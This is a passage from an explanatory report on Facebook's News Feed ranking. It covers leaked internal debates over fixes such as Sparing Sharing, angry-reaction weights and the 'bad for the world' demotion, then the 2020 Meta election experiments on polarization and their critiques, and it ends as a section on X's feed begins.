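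Facebook never gave a direct answer about Lee's finding. It declined to tell the Journal what it had done in response, and a spokeswoman said the company had learned a lot since 2016. When the senators asked for any internal research on how the platform amplified extremist groups, Facebook (2020) described a program that directs people who search for white supremacist terms to organizations that help members leave hate groups. Its letter also said of hateful content, "There is no incentive for us to do anything but remove it." Facebook enclosed no research and didn't mention the 64% figure.

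Facebook later promised to stop recommending political groups ahead of the 2020 election, but it kept recommending some of them. According to The Markup's *Leaked Facebook Documents Reveal How Company Failed on Election Promise* (2021), employees traced part of the failure to stale data. Facebook updated its list of political groups in real time, but servers and users' devices kept old recommendations for a day or two. In this case, the software failed to carry out its operator's instruction. In March 2021, Zuckerberg told Congress that the recommendations had stopped. He also acknowledged that stopping them was unlikely to reduce engagement much, according to *Three times Mark Zuckerberg misled Congress about extremism and misinformation on Facebook*, a critical account of the hearing by the advocacy group Media Matters.

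### Common Ground and Sparing Sharing

Through much of 2017 and 2018, a Facebook task force named Common Ground looked for ways to make the platform less polarizing, with the backing of Chris Cox, then chief product officer. It found that some groups, often ones about hobbies, brought people of different backgrounds together, while others bred hostility toward outsiders. The team chose to target the vilification of opponents, and decided not to police opinions or try to change anyone's beliefs.

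The proposed remedies were modest. If two members of a parenting group fought about vaccines, the moderators could move the argument into a temporary subgroup or limit how often people posted about it. Another proposal was to recommend a wider range of groups than people would ordinarily come across. In a mid-2018 document, the team warned that such changes might lower engagement and called some of them "antigrowth." The warning was a forecast, not a test result. The team later disbanded, and Horwitz and Seetharaman report that Cox had lost most of the fights he took on.

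The best-documented fight was over Sparing Sharing, a proposal to reduce the spread of posts that hyperactive users disproportionately favored. Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommendation system before he joined Facebook's integrity staff, wanted to make this change. A ranking system that learns from engagement gets a hundred times as many signals from a user who likes, shares or comments on 1,500 posts as from one who interacts with 15. Hyperactive accounts were far more partisan than ordinary users, and some were on the platform for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts. Under the proposal, the far left and far right would have lost the most reach.

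Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, objected. According to people who heard him, he asked about a hypothetical Girl Scout troop whose members shared constantly to sell cookies. Kaplan told the Journal he didn't remember the Girl Scout example but had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followings. Zuckerberg heard both sides in a short meeting and approved the change, but cut its weight by 80%. He also asked the staff not to bring him something like that again, according to people briefed on the meeting.

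Politics explains much of this better than growth does. Facebook had found a larger network of hyperpartisan publishers and accounts on the American far right than on the far left, so even a rule against clickbait headlines affected conservative pages more. Republicans were already accusing the company of bias. Each significant new ranking proposal from the integrity staff needed approval from the policy, legal, marketing and public-relations departments, and that process killed a system for classifying hyperpolarized content. Lindsey Shepard, who helped set up the approval process, defended it as a check on engineers who might let their own politics shape the platform. Uribe left within the year, frustrated with executives' narrow focus on how such changes would affect American politics.

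### Turning ranking off

In February 2018, a month after Zuckerberg announced MSI, a Facebook researcher went much further than any of these proposals and almost entirely turned off News Feed ranking for 0.05% of users. That would be half a million people even if Facebook had only one billion users. In *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment*, Kantrowitz (2021) broke the story from a leaked report, and Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* gives the main results.

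Engagement fell significantly, and people hid 50% more posts. They saw more posts from groups and twice as many from public pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented on one. They also spent longer scrolling in search of something interesting and saw more ads, so Facebook made more money from them.

This is evidence against the view that Facebook ranked its feed simply to sell more ads. A company interested only in the next quarter's revenue would have turned ranking off for everybody. Facebook kept it, presumably because executives expected annoyed users to drift away, though the reported results don't cover enough time to show whether they would have. Facebook had shown a similar preference that January. Fortune's *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (2018) reports that Zuckerberg said changes to the feed had cut use of the service by roughly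 50 million hours a day, and that Facebook would be stronger in the long term. Facebook could afford to be patient, since quarterly revenue had just risen 47%. Still, the goal that best explains these choices is to keep people coming back and interacting, with the revenue to follow.

The test is also awkward for critics who want ranking abolished. If ranking served only the company, users should have been happier without it, but they hid 50% more posts than people with the usual feed. One Techdirt reader objected that hiding a post needn't mean displeasure. That may be true of any single post, but it doesn't explain the increase.

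The unranked feed was a weak comparison, though. Facebook normally suppressed those posts from unfollowed public pages "massively," the researcher wrote, because users kept complaining about their quality. Turning off ranking also turned off that suppression, so the test can't show that users missed the part of ranking that predicted comments and shares.

The participants had also built up their lists of friends and pages under a ranked feed. A user who had accepted 600 acquaintances, knowing that ranking would hide most of them, would suddenly see posts from all of them. After a year, that user might have cut the list to 80 and liked the result. A brief test on such users is therefore weak evidence about a feed that had never been ranked.

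### The angry reaction

Facebook took three years to correct the points it gave emoji reactions. In 2018 it cut the value of all five reactions from five likes each to four. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on low-quality political news, misinformation, toxic posts and anti-vaccine content. That July, staff began circulating a proposal to count each of several reactions as one like or as nothing. Facebook was close to applying such a change worldwide when someone stopped it at the last minute. A staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution won out" by declining to distinguish one emotion from another. Staff raised the idea again later that year, but the weights still did not change.

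In 2020, research showed that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, whoever they came from. Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5 likes, and in September it cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Its data scientists then found that users were getting less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence. According to a document The Washington Post saw, activity on Facebook didn't change.

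The small downside isn't very surprising. Users clicked "angry" about 429 million times a week, against 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, those clicks would have carried only about 3% as much weight as the likes, so the ranker lost little information by ignoring them. Facebook changed other weights in the same period and stopped counting single-character comments, so one can't credit the whole improvement to ignoring the angry reaction.

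Nobody, including Facebook, gained much from the old setting. In a public reply, Zuckerberg had encouraged people to use "angry" to show that they disliked something, but the ranker counted each of those clicks in favor of showing them more of it. A comment containing only a full stop had counted as much as 15 likes. The average post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and a few reached a billion. Facebook's standard penalty for a bad post was to halve its score, so a post with a billion points stayed at the top of the feed even after the penalty.

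The delay is harder to excuse. The documents attribute the 2019 refusal to caution about treating emotions differently. One employee had also called anger a "core human emotion," and another had pointed out that protest movements against corrupt governments may depend on it. Those worries are reasonable, but they don't explain why an angry reaction should count as much as four likes.

### Fixes that cost visits

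Facebook's data scientists also wanted to change a part of the formula called "downstream MSI," which raised a post in a user's feed if the system predicted that people further along the chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. In early tests, reducing this term for political and health posts made false content spread less, and Facebook adopted the change for those topics in the spring of 2020.

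Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend it. Hagey and Horwitz quote the memo she wrote to colleagues after the meeting in April 2020: "Mark doesn't think we could go broad." He was open to testing the idea, she wrote, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

Because Facebook restricted it to political and health posts, the fix could hardly reduce total engagement much. Political content was about 6% of what people saw at the height of the 2020 campaign, according to Facebook's *Extremism is bad for our business* (2021). Zuckerberg refused to apply the fix to the rest of the feed, where most of the engagement was, unless someone could show that it would not reduce engagement. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom said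 the drawbacks of engagement metrics had come to outweigh the benefits for sensitive topics.

Stepanov's memo records a condition but no measured loss. The clearest case of one came in November 2020, in experiments that staff named "P(Bad for the World)." *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), in The New York Times, reported the experiments from an internal summary.

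Facebook asked users whether particular posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to answer "bad" for posts that reached many people. The team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad and demoted those posts in the feed. This made objectionable posts less visible, but users opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the summary reads. The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. Facebook approved this second version, which left more objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first but did not reduce sessions or time spent on Facebook.

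A user might call an accurate report of a massacre "bad for the world" because the massacre was, and a model trained on such survey answers would bury some real news. But the summary gives the loss of sessions as the reason for trying something else, and doesn't mention this problem.

Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, told the Times that the company never changed News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the paper's sources had no power over decisions. Time spent could still have been one reason among several, and the metric at issue was sessions. Guy Rosen, who ran the integrity division, answered complaints about other shelved projects more fully. One would have notified people who had interacted with false news. Another, which demoted posts that attract floods of hateful comments, applied to groups but not to pages. Employees said the policy staff had feared the effect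 on right-wing publishers. Rosen said that the notifications hadn't worked as well as hoped, and made the good point that applying the second tool to pages would let anyone get a page's posts demoted by spamming them with abuse.

Four months later, according to the record published by the U.S. Congress, Zuckerberg testified that it was "not accurate" to claim that algorithms feed people content that makes them angry because it is good for business. The angry-reaction change supports him, since removing the bonus did not reduce user activity. But posts that users thought were bad for the world did bring people back to the app, and Facebook kept some that its own model could have removed.

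### Faithful to growth, or a crude proxy

| Change | Reported effect on harm | Reported effect on use | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing Sharing (2017) | No test result reported | None reported | Adopted with its weight cut by 80% |
| Less downstream MSI, political and health posts (2020) | Less false content | None reported | Adopted |
| Less downstream MSI, all posts (2020) | None reported | Feared loss of MSI | Refused unless nearly free |
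| Angry reaction set to zero (2020) | Less misinformation and graphic violence | None | Adopted after refusals in 2019 |
| Strong "bad for the world" demotion (2020) | Fewer objectionable posts | Fewer sessions | Dropped |
| Weaker "bad for the world" demotion (2020) | Smaller reduction | None | Adopted |

Most of the table fits either a crude proxy that leadership was willing to correct or a feed designed to serve growth, because even a company that cares only about growth has no reason to reject an improvement that doesn't reduce it. The exception is the strong "bad for the world" demotion, which was known to reduce visits. Facebook dropped it for a version that left more of the bad posts in place.

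This was a single decision, and the public knows little about it. The Times didn't report how large the drop in sessions was, and a loss of 0.1% would support a different judgment of the company than a loss of 5%. The test was also early. Facebook's own two-year experiment, in which users without the quality terms became more active at first and less active later, suggests that the strong demotion might eventually have made up for the lost sessions. If so, the executives who preferred the weaker version misjudged their own interests.

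The leaks probably also exaggerate how often Facebook refused fixes, because refusals make better news stories than launches. In *Investments to Fight Polarization*, Rosen (2020) complained that the Journal had picked "a couple of isolated initiatives" and ignored dozens of changes the company had made. Rosen was an interested party, but the documents that Cameron and colleagues published include launch notices for fixes that got little press. One fix boosted political posts that people were likely to find worth their time. Another used predictions of anger to weaken the effect of angry reactions on ranking.

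Even so, the evidence favors the view that Facebook's feed was operator-aligned, if the feed includes the people and tests that decided what went into it. The formula alone often served the company poorly. It rewarded full stops and misread angry clicks, and Zuckerberg was protecting MSI in 2020 although the ranking team had concluded a year earlier that optimizing for it no longer increased sessions. But each new version had to pass tests that tracked sessions and win approval from executives who asked how much engagement it would lose. This kept the feed close to what the company wanted even when particular weights were badly chosen. The no-ranking test also supports this view, since ranking produced more engagement than no ranking, and Facebook kept it even though doing so gave up some short-run revenue.

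The rejected fixes are weaker evidence that the market distorted Facebook's choices. The strong demotion and the wider downstream MSI fix support that idea because they conflicted with a growth metric. But Sparing Sharing and the classifier for hyperpolarized content met objections about fairness to publishers and how American conservatives would react. Uribe noted that in other countries, proposals like his did not mainly affect the right. A company worried about hostile politicians can leave harmful posts in its feed even if they earn it nothing.

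## The 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Facebook's leaked documents show what its staff thought the feed was doing and which fixes their managers would accept. The best evidence on whether a different feed would have changed users' politics comes from experiments that Meta, Facebook's parent company, ran with outside academics around the 2020 presidential election. Each experiment gave some users an altered feed, or no feed at all, and compared their opinions with those of similar users. People saw very different posts, and in some experiments spent much less time on the platform, but their political opinions barely changed.

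### How the researchers set it up

Meta's researchers approached two professors, Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who recruited 15 more academics. The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) describes the terms. The academics chose the questions and designs, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. The lead academic authors had the final say over the text, and Meta could not suppress a finding.

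Savchuk (2023) reports in *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* that Meta paid for the research and kept the data on individuals but did not pay the academics. Nine of them had another financial or advisory tie to the company, such as a grant, a fee or stock, according to the disclosures in the project's 2024 paper. The teams registered their analysis plans before they had the data, which makes it hard to search for a flattering result afterwards. They planned 16 studies, according to CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*, and at least ten had appeared by July 2026.

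In August and September 2020, Meta put an invitation to join the experiments at the top of people's feeds. On Facebook, 14.6 million people saw it and 193,880 (1.3%) agreed. Meta randomly assigned volunteers to the ordinary feed or an altered one from 24 September to 23 December. Volunteers answered up to five surveys, two before this period and three during it, while Meta recorded what they saw and did on the platform.

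The volunteers were unusually keen users. They were also more liberal than Facebook users in general, so the researchers weighted the survey results to match the wider population.

### What changed on the screen

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) is the most relevant to the complaint about engagement ranking, because it switched some participants from a ranked feed to a chronological one. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), by the same lead researchers, removed all reshared posts from another group's feeds. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) showed people about a third fewer posts from friends, pages and groups on their own political side.

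| Change to the Facebook feed | Political content | Untrustworthy content | Time on Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | Up 15% | Up 69% | Down about 21% |
| No reshares | Down nearly 20% | Down 31% | Down about 5% |
| A third less from like-minded sources | Slightly down | Down about 28% | No detectable change |

The project reported time on Facebook relative to the average American user, which makes the effect of the chronological feed easy to misread. Participants with the ordinary feed spent 73% more time each day than that average, mostly because heavy users volunteered, and participants with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological feed therefore reduced use by about 21%, from 1.73 times the average to 1.37 times. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) mistakenly gives the fall as 73%.

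That is still a large loss for any business, and it is good evidence that ranking does what the company wants. Some of the lost time went to TikTok and YouTube, which also rank by predicted engagement, so the experiment compared the ordinary feed with chronological Facebook plus somewhat more time on other companies' ranked feeds.

Compared with a chronological feed, Facebook's engagement ranking showed participants fewer posts from untrustworthy sources but more uncivil ones. Untrustworthy sources supplied about 2.6% of posts in the ordinary feed and about 4.4% in the chronological one, which lacks the ranking terms that push such sources down. Uncivil posts, about 3.2% of what participants saw, fell by 43% in the chronological feed. This fits what Facebook's staff had written in 2018 about rude posts and the rewards for comments, though it doesn't show which part of the ranking was responsible.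 On Instagram, uncivil posts did not fall.

Facebook's data scientists had also warned that misinformation was unusually common among reshares, and the reshare experiment supported them. But removing reshares also cut the political news in participants' feeds by more than half, and much of the lost news was reliable. Andrew Guess, one of the lead researchers, said that content from trustworthy sources was "even more prevalent among reshares" than misleading content. Participants without reshares ended up knowing less about the news, at least within the sample.

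The like-minded experiment tried to break up echo chambers. Meta's software scored each user from 0 (left) to 1 (right) and gave pages and groups the average score of their audiences. For participants in the altered group, the feed demoted everything from sources on their side. This included nonpolitical posts, which the researchers reasoned can also signal which side a person belongs to. They used the strongest demotion that would not leave some people with a nearly empty feed.

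On a typical day, participants with the ordinary feed viewed 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources. The other group viewed 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources. Most of the replacement posts came from sources with no clear leaning, and some came from sources on the opposing side. This group also commented on and reshared the remaining like-minded posts at a higher rate than before.

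This feed had slightly less incivility than the usual one and fewer posts from sources that repeatedly published misinformation, and it did not detectably reduce viewing time on Facebook. A company that cared only about viewing time had no reason to reject it, although people reacted to and commented on like-minded posts less in total because they saw fewer of them.

### Whether ranking sorts people by politics

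A fourth paper observed feeds without changing them. *Asymmetric Ideological Segregation in Exposure to Political News on Facebook* (2023), led by Sandra González-Bailón and David Lazer, used aggregate data on 208 million American adults to follow about 640,000 political news links from September 2020 to February 2021. For each link, the team counted how many people could have seen it because a friend, page or group had posted it, how many saw it, and how many clicked on it or responded to it.

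"Asymmetric Ideological Segregation in Exposure to Political News on Facebook" measured segregation as the conservative share of the audience for news that a typical conservative sees, minus the conservative share of the audience for news that a typical liberal sees. If those shares were 65% and 30%, the score would be 0.35, which is about what the study found when it grouped links by website. Conservatives saw a large body of news that almost no liberals saw, and there was no liberal equivalent of the same size. Of the widely posted political links that Meta's fact-checkers rated false, 97% had more conservative viewers than liberal ones, though such links were a very small share of the total.

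How much ranking added to segregation is disputed. The paper reported that segregation was higher in what people saw than in what they could have seen, and the cover of that issue of *Science* read "Wired to Split." *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, by Solomon Messing, argues that this result depends on grouping links by website. Messing worked at Facebook until January 2020 and had co-written an earlier study of the same question. YouTube hosts videos from the far left and the far right, so a measure that treats it as one source counts its audience as mixed. If ranking shows fewer YouTube links and more from ordinary news sites, segregation will seem to rise even if nobody sees a more partisan story.

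When segregation is measured story by story, the increase disappears on average. There is still a small but real increase for links that users and pages posted, and a decrease for links from groups. Messing also found, in the supplement to the chronological-feed paper, that the ranked feed showed people less political content from like-minded sources than a chronological feed did. The story-by-story measure is the better one, and the González-Bailón paper itself warns that grouping by website understates segregation. These results therefore give little support to the idea that Facebook's ranking in 2020 trapped people in a bubble.

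Besides ranking posts, Facebook recommends friends, pages and groups, and none of these experiments changed those recommendations. The connections people already had came partly from such recommendations, and Monica Lee had traced extremist group joins in Germany to the same features.

### How false posts reached people

*The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, which appeared in the journal *Sociological Science* in December 2024, reconstructed how posts spread between users. The researchers represented each post's spread as a tree, with the original post at the root and a new layer for each round of resharing. They analyzed the 12.1 million posts that American users had shared at least 100 times between July 2020 and February 2021. Meta had labeled about 114,000 of these as misinformation.

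Most popular posts spread like a broadcast, from a page directly to many of its followers. Misinformation relied more on long chains of resharing. These chains grew slowly, contrary to earlier research on how false news travels, and a tiny minority of users, older and more conservative than average, did most of the resharing. This is relevant to the fix that Zuckerberg declined to extend in 2020, because demoting posts based on what happens further down a chain would affect misinformation more than most other material.

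*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper from the project, measures how many posts people saw from sources that had repeatedly published misinformation. These posts made up 1.1% of the median user's feed on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram. The figures come from UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary by Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies online misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney. About 23% of Facebook accounts received nearly 80% of the untrustworthy content. Among the most exposed 2.5%, it made up roughly 60% of the political and social posts they saw from pages and groups.

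Rizoiu points out that a source counted as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it at least twice. Those partners published about 300 American fact-checks in January 2020. Software then matched their verdicts to many more posts, but anything they missed counted as trustworthy, so the finding that exposure to untrustworthy sources was rare applies only to the sources that were caught. Researchers have estimated the impact of what fact-checkers miss only for posts about COVID vaccines, where misleading material that nobody flagged had about 46 times the total impact of the material that fact-checkers caught.

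In *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 49 organized networks that hid who they were and that Meta had removed. Some had political aims, and others used politics to draw people in for profit. The networks reached at least 37 million American Facebook users, about 15% of the total. Three of them accounted for more than 70% of the people reached, mainly because ordinary users reshared their posts. Among participants who saw any of this material before the election, it made up an average of only 0.3% of the political posts they viewed.

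### What happened to people's opinions

None of the altered feeds detectably changed polarization. Switching to a chronological feed, removing reshares and reducing content from like-minded sources made no detectable difference to participants' hostility toward the other party or to how moderate they were on the issues. In the 2026 study, Meta removed posts from untrustworthy sources for half of nearly 16,000 volunteers. Exposure to those sources fell by about 70%, but none of the measured outcomes detectably changed, even among the people who had been seeing the most of this content, though the estimates for that smaller group are less precise.

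In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) tested removing political ads for the last six weeks of the campaign, with 36,906 users in the Facebook experiment. They likewise found no detectable effects overall or among supporters of either party.

The most drastic experiment paid people to stop using the platform. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election. The rest were offered $25 to stay off for just the first week, so that everyone had some experience of leaving, and the study compares the two groups over the remaining five weeks. During those weeks,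 15 to 20% of the $150 group used the platform on a given day, compared with roughly 90% of the $25 group.

Staying off Facebook made people worse at telling real recent news events from invented ones, by about 0.1 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average). They may also have believed fewer false stories, such as the claim that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast, but this improvement was less than half as large and was not statistically significant after correction for testing many outcomes at once. They posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions, but their voter turnout did not change.

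The team estimated that staying off Facebook would have moved votes slightly away from Trump, equivalent to 1.3% of his voters switching to Biden. A shift of that size could decide a close election. But the estimate just missed the threshold for statistical significance that the team had set in advance, and it was larger than the tiny change in people's opinion of Trump would predict, so it is tentative.

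*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) reports small improvements in an index of happiness, depression and anxiety from the same experiment, of 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Instagram estimate is not significant after correction. It was largest, at 0.111, for women aged 18 to 24.

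### What the results rule out

"No detectable change" can mean that an effect is absent or that a study was too small to find it. The study by Nyhan and colleagues was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each of its eight main outcomes. If people's answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. Seven of the eight estimates were 0.03 or smaller, which would move that person no further than about the 51st. The eighth, on whether people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology, was 0.056, in the direction of more partisan consistency among people who saw fewer like-minded posts.

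The deactivation study estimated that deactivating Facebook reduced affective polarization by 0.031 standard deviations and deactivating Instagram reduced it by 0.030. The 95% confidence interval for Facebook, roughly the range of true effects consistent with the data, ran from a reduction of 0.062 to almost zero. Neither result was statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested, though similar small estimates from two separate samples are slightly more suggestive of an effect than either would be alone. For polarization on the issues, the study ruled out effects larger than 0.04 standard deviations in either direction.

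These limits are tight enough to rule out a claim many people believed in 2020, that changing the feed would calm its readers within weeks. The best experiments so far also do not support the statement by Edelman and colleagues that feeds increase political polarization.

Whether the limits are tight enough depends on what they are compared with. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. They call their estimates small relative to that trend, and over four decades they are. But the 0.031 reduction, reached in five weeks, also equals about a year and a half of average growth. If it is real, it could be a one-time relief from daily irritation or the start of something larger, and the experiment can't distinguish these.

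A harder problem is that an experiment this short could miss a slow but important effect. Suppose, implausibly, that Facebook's ranking caused the entire rise in affective polarization, that its effect built up steadily, and that changing the feed stopped the growth without reversing it. Three months of a better feed would then prevent three months of growth, or about 0.005 standard deviations. The smallest effect on affective polarization that the like-minded study could reliably detect was 0.019. Detecting an effect of 0.005 would take around 300,000 participants, more than the whole project recruited. Messing cites a review of the first papers in which Dean Eckles and Tom Cunningham made the same general point, that the data are too noisy to detect small effects that compound.

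None of this is evidence that a slow effect exists. Nyhan and colleagues checked whether their results differed by age or by how long someone had been on Facebook, and found no sign that they did. This is only weak evidence against a build-up over years, because participants who had joined long ago had already absorbed whatever effect there was.

Opinions might also have not changed for more ordinary reasons. Politics made up only about 7% of what the median user saw on Facebook. People also got political news from television and friends, and hardly anyone could avoid the election in its last weeks. Magdalena Wojcieszak, one of the lead researchers, says in the University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media* that most people "are simply not very interested in politics," and that those who do see untrustworthy material already hold firm views. Neil Malhotra, another lead researcher,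 told Savchuk that attitudes are "very sticky."

For ethical reasons, the researchers also tested only a reduction in people's exposure to like-minded content, not an increase. Nyhan and colleagues say an increase might have had a bigger effect. An experiment on X gives that possibility some support. Switching a ranked feed on and switching it off had unequal effects, according to PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*.

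### Effects that pass between people

Like any experiment on individuals, these experiments do not measure effects that spread from one person to another. About one in 1,200 of Facebook's American users took part, so nearly everyone a participant knew still had the ordinary ranked feed.

A participant whose feed was switched to chronological order could still be influenced by ranking through other people. For example, the participant's cousin may still have a ranked feed. The cousin sees an angry article near the top and shares it, and the participant sees it an hour later because it is new. The cousin has also learned over the years which of their own posts get comments, and writes accordingly. At Thanksgiving the two of them argue about the article. Ranking has shaped most of what the participant read and heard, but this person is counted in the experiment as free of it. Iyer lists this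 indirect influence among the researchers' own explanations for their results.

The experiments also cannot measure how feeds change what publishers produce, because any such change would affect both groups equally. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* makes this criticism of the chronological-feed study. Economists call such system-wide responses "general equilibrium" effects. Allcott and colleagues list them among the limits of their own study, noting that news outlets might cover different things if millions of people left Facebook together.

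Malhotra suggests that the ranked feed may have made politicians, campaign workers and activists more extreme, and they shape the debate that everybody else hears. The European parties that complained to Facebook in 2019 described a similar effect. The experiments would also miss this group, because a sample of ordinary users includes too few such people to noticeably change the average.

No one knows how much such spillovers led the experiments to understate the effect of ranking. Measuring this would require changing the feed for everyone in some towns or countries but not in others, then tracking what politicians and newspapers did as well as what readers thought.

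### The emergency measures

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) found a problem with the comparison because Meta had changed the ordinary feed during the experiment. After the election it introduced 63 temporary emergency ("break-glass") measures to slow the spread of false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not mentioned these measures in their paper. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, so more than half of it fell after election day.

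Bagchi and colleagues used a different Meta dataset, which records views of links to more than a thousand news outlets, and rated the outlets with Media Bias/Fact Check. During the period from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by around 24%. Ratings from another service, NewsGuard, gave similar results.

Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. The 69% increase in the table is the same gap, measured relative to the ranked feed. The new paper argues that the temporary measures may explain a considerable part of that gap, so it does not establish that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation.

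A rough calculation gives an idea of how much the measures mattered. If they cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% for the whole three months and didn't affect the chronological feed, then without them the ranked feed would still have had about 22% less of it than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. If they worked only from election day on, it would have had about 32% less. But the two studies define untrustworthy content differently. Guess and colleagues counted posts from sources with two or more reports against them, while Bagchi and colleagues counted links to low-rated outlets. A wave of false election claims in those same weeks also makes the 24% harder to interpret, and nobody outside Meta knows exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did.

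The diffusion study also suggests that Meta's measures worked. Views of large chains of misinformation fell almost to zero in the two weeks before the election, when the researchers understood that Meta was already introducing emergency rules. This timing does not match the drop that began on 3 November, and the two papers measured different things, but both suggest that the company could greatly reduce this material when it wanted to.

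The critique also applies to the findings on polarization. If the ordinary feed contained unusually little untrustworthy content that autumn, the experiments compared an altered feed with a better version of Facebook than people had before or since. The experiments found no difference in attitudes, but they might have found one if the ranked feed had contained more of that content. Rizoiu makes the same objection to the 2026 study of untrustworthy sources, which removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, in addition to whatever the emergency measures had already removed.

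*Science* published the critique with a reply from the original researchers and an editorial by its editor-in-chief, H. Holden Thorp. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* describes the reply and the editorial. The original researchers agreed that nobody should apply their results to versions of the ranking from outside the study period. They said their conclusions stood, and that they had already warned in the paper that a different ranking might have produced different results. This is a fair defense of the paper's wording, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the ranking had changed partway through the study, because a general warning about other algorithms would not have told readers about that change.

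Thorp asked Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin–Madison professor who had been the project's independent observer, whether Facebook should have been more open with the academics. Wagner said Facebook had announced the changes publicly, but the researchers had not discussed them much. He said the omission "doesn't do Facebook any favors" among people already looking for things it has hidden. Meta told Thorp that it had been forthcoming.

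Bagchi and colleagues also warn that a company which knows when researchers are studying it could improve its algorithm during the study, though they don't accuse Meta of doing so. Meta had an obvious reason for the measures apart from the study, since people were claiming that the election had been stolen.

Meta ended the measures by March 2021. The critique cites internal documents and interviews in which some employees said the company did so for the sake of growth. Anthony Paik, one of the critique's co-authors, told reporters that platforms can reduce misinformation "but may not have financial incentives to do so." The decision resembles Facebook's choice in 2020 to drop the strong "bad for the world" demotion because people opened the app less often. The evidence here is thinner, though, because no leaked test result shows how keeping the emergency measures would have affected visits,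 and a company might have other reasons to stop using rules it wrote for an emergency.

### How independent the research was

Wagner called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path-breaking," but also said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the academics' independence, Iyer reports. He called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against making it the model for future research. In the break-glass episode, for example, Meta could not change the text of the papers, but it controlled the feed used for comparison, and the outside researchers had to know which changes to the feed they should ask about.

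Meta's staff also did much of the technical work. The 2026 paper on untrustworthy sources has 30 authors, 12 of them current or former Meta employees, and it used Meta's own systems to identify those sources. Malhotra's answer, he told Savchuk, is that companies hold this kind of data, so researchers can collaborate with them, wait for the law to change, or not do the work. Outsiders could have learned little about these questions, so it's hard to say that he chose wrongly.

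According to Messing, Meta's communications staff presented the 2023 papers as clearing the company. He calls that reading wrong, even though he thinks the evidence for a filter bubble is weak. The experiments did show that Facebook's ranking had no large, quick effect on the opinions of the adults who used it that autumn. They did not examine its effects over the previous decade or on politicians and publishers. *Science*'s cover overstated the case against the company, since none of the experiments found that the feed had polarized users.

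Rizoiu expects platforms to use the 2026 paper the same way, as a reason to stop removing misinformation. Meta had already ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, which left it without a list of repeat offenders to remove. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues write that the intervention they tested "is no longer possible" there, and that exposure to falsehoods "could increase considerably."

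## Experiments and audits of X's feed

The experiments on Facebook and Instagram needed Meta's cooperation, and Meta could change the ordinary feed while they ran. Researchers have found ways to study X, formerly Twitter, without the company's permission. In 2023 its users could choose between "For you," the default tab, which ranked posts and added some from accounts they didn't follow, and "Following," which was chronological. Researchers can pay people to use only one tab, or ask volunteers to install a browser extension that copies the feed or reorders it before it appears.

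In *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, Joshua Tucker, who helped lead the Meta project, and Jennifer Allen discuss the advantages of running experiments without a platform's cooperation. Platforms rarely agree to take part in studies, and even when one does, its later changes can make the findings obsolete. But independent studies have much smaller samples than the Meta project did, the extensions work only on desktop computers, and researchers often have to rely on participants to report which tab they used. X can also change its ranking during a study without telling anyone.

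### What the ranked feed adds

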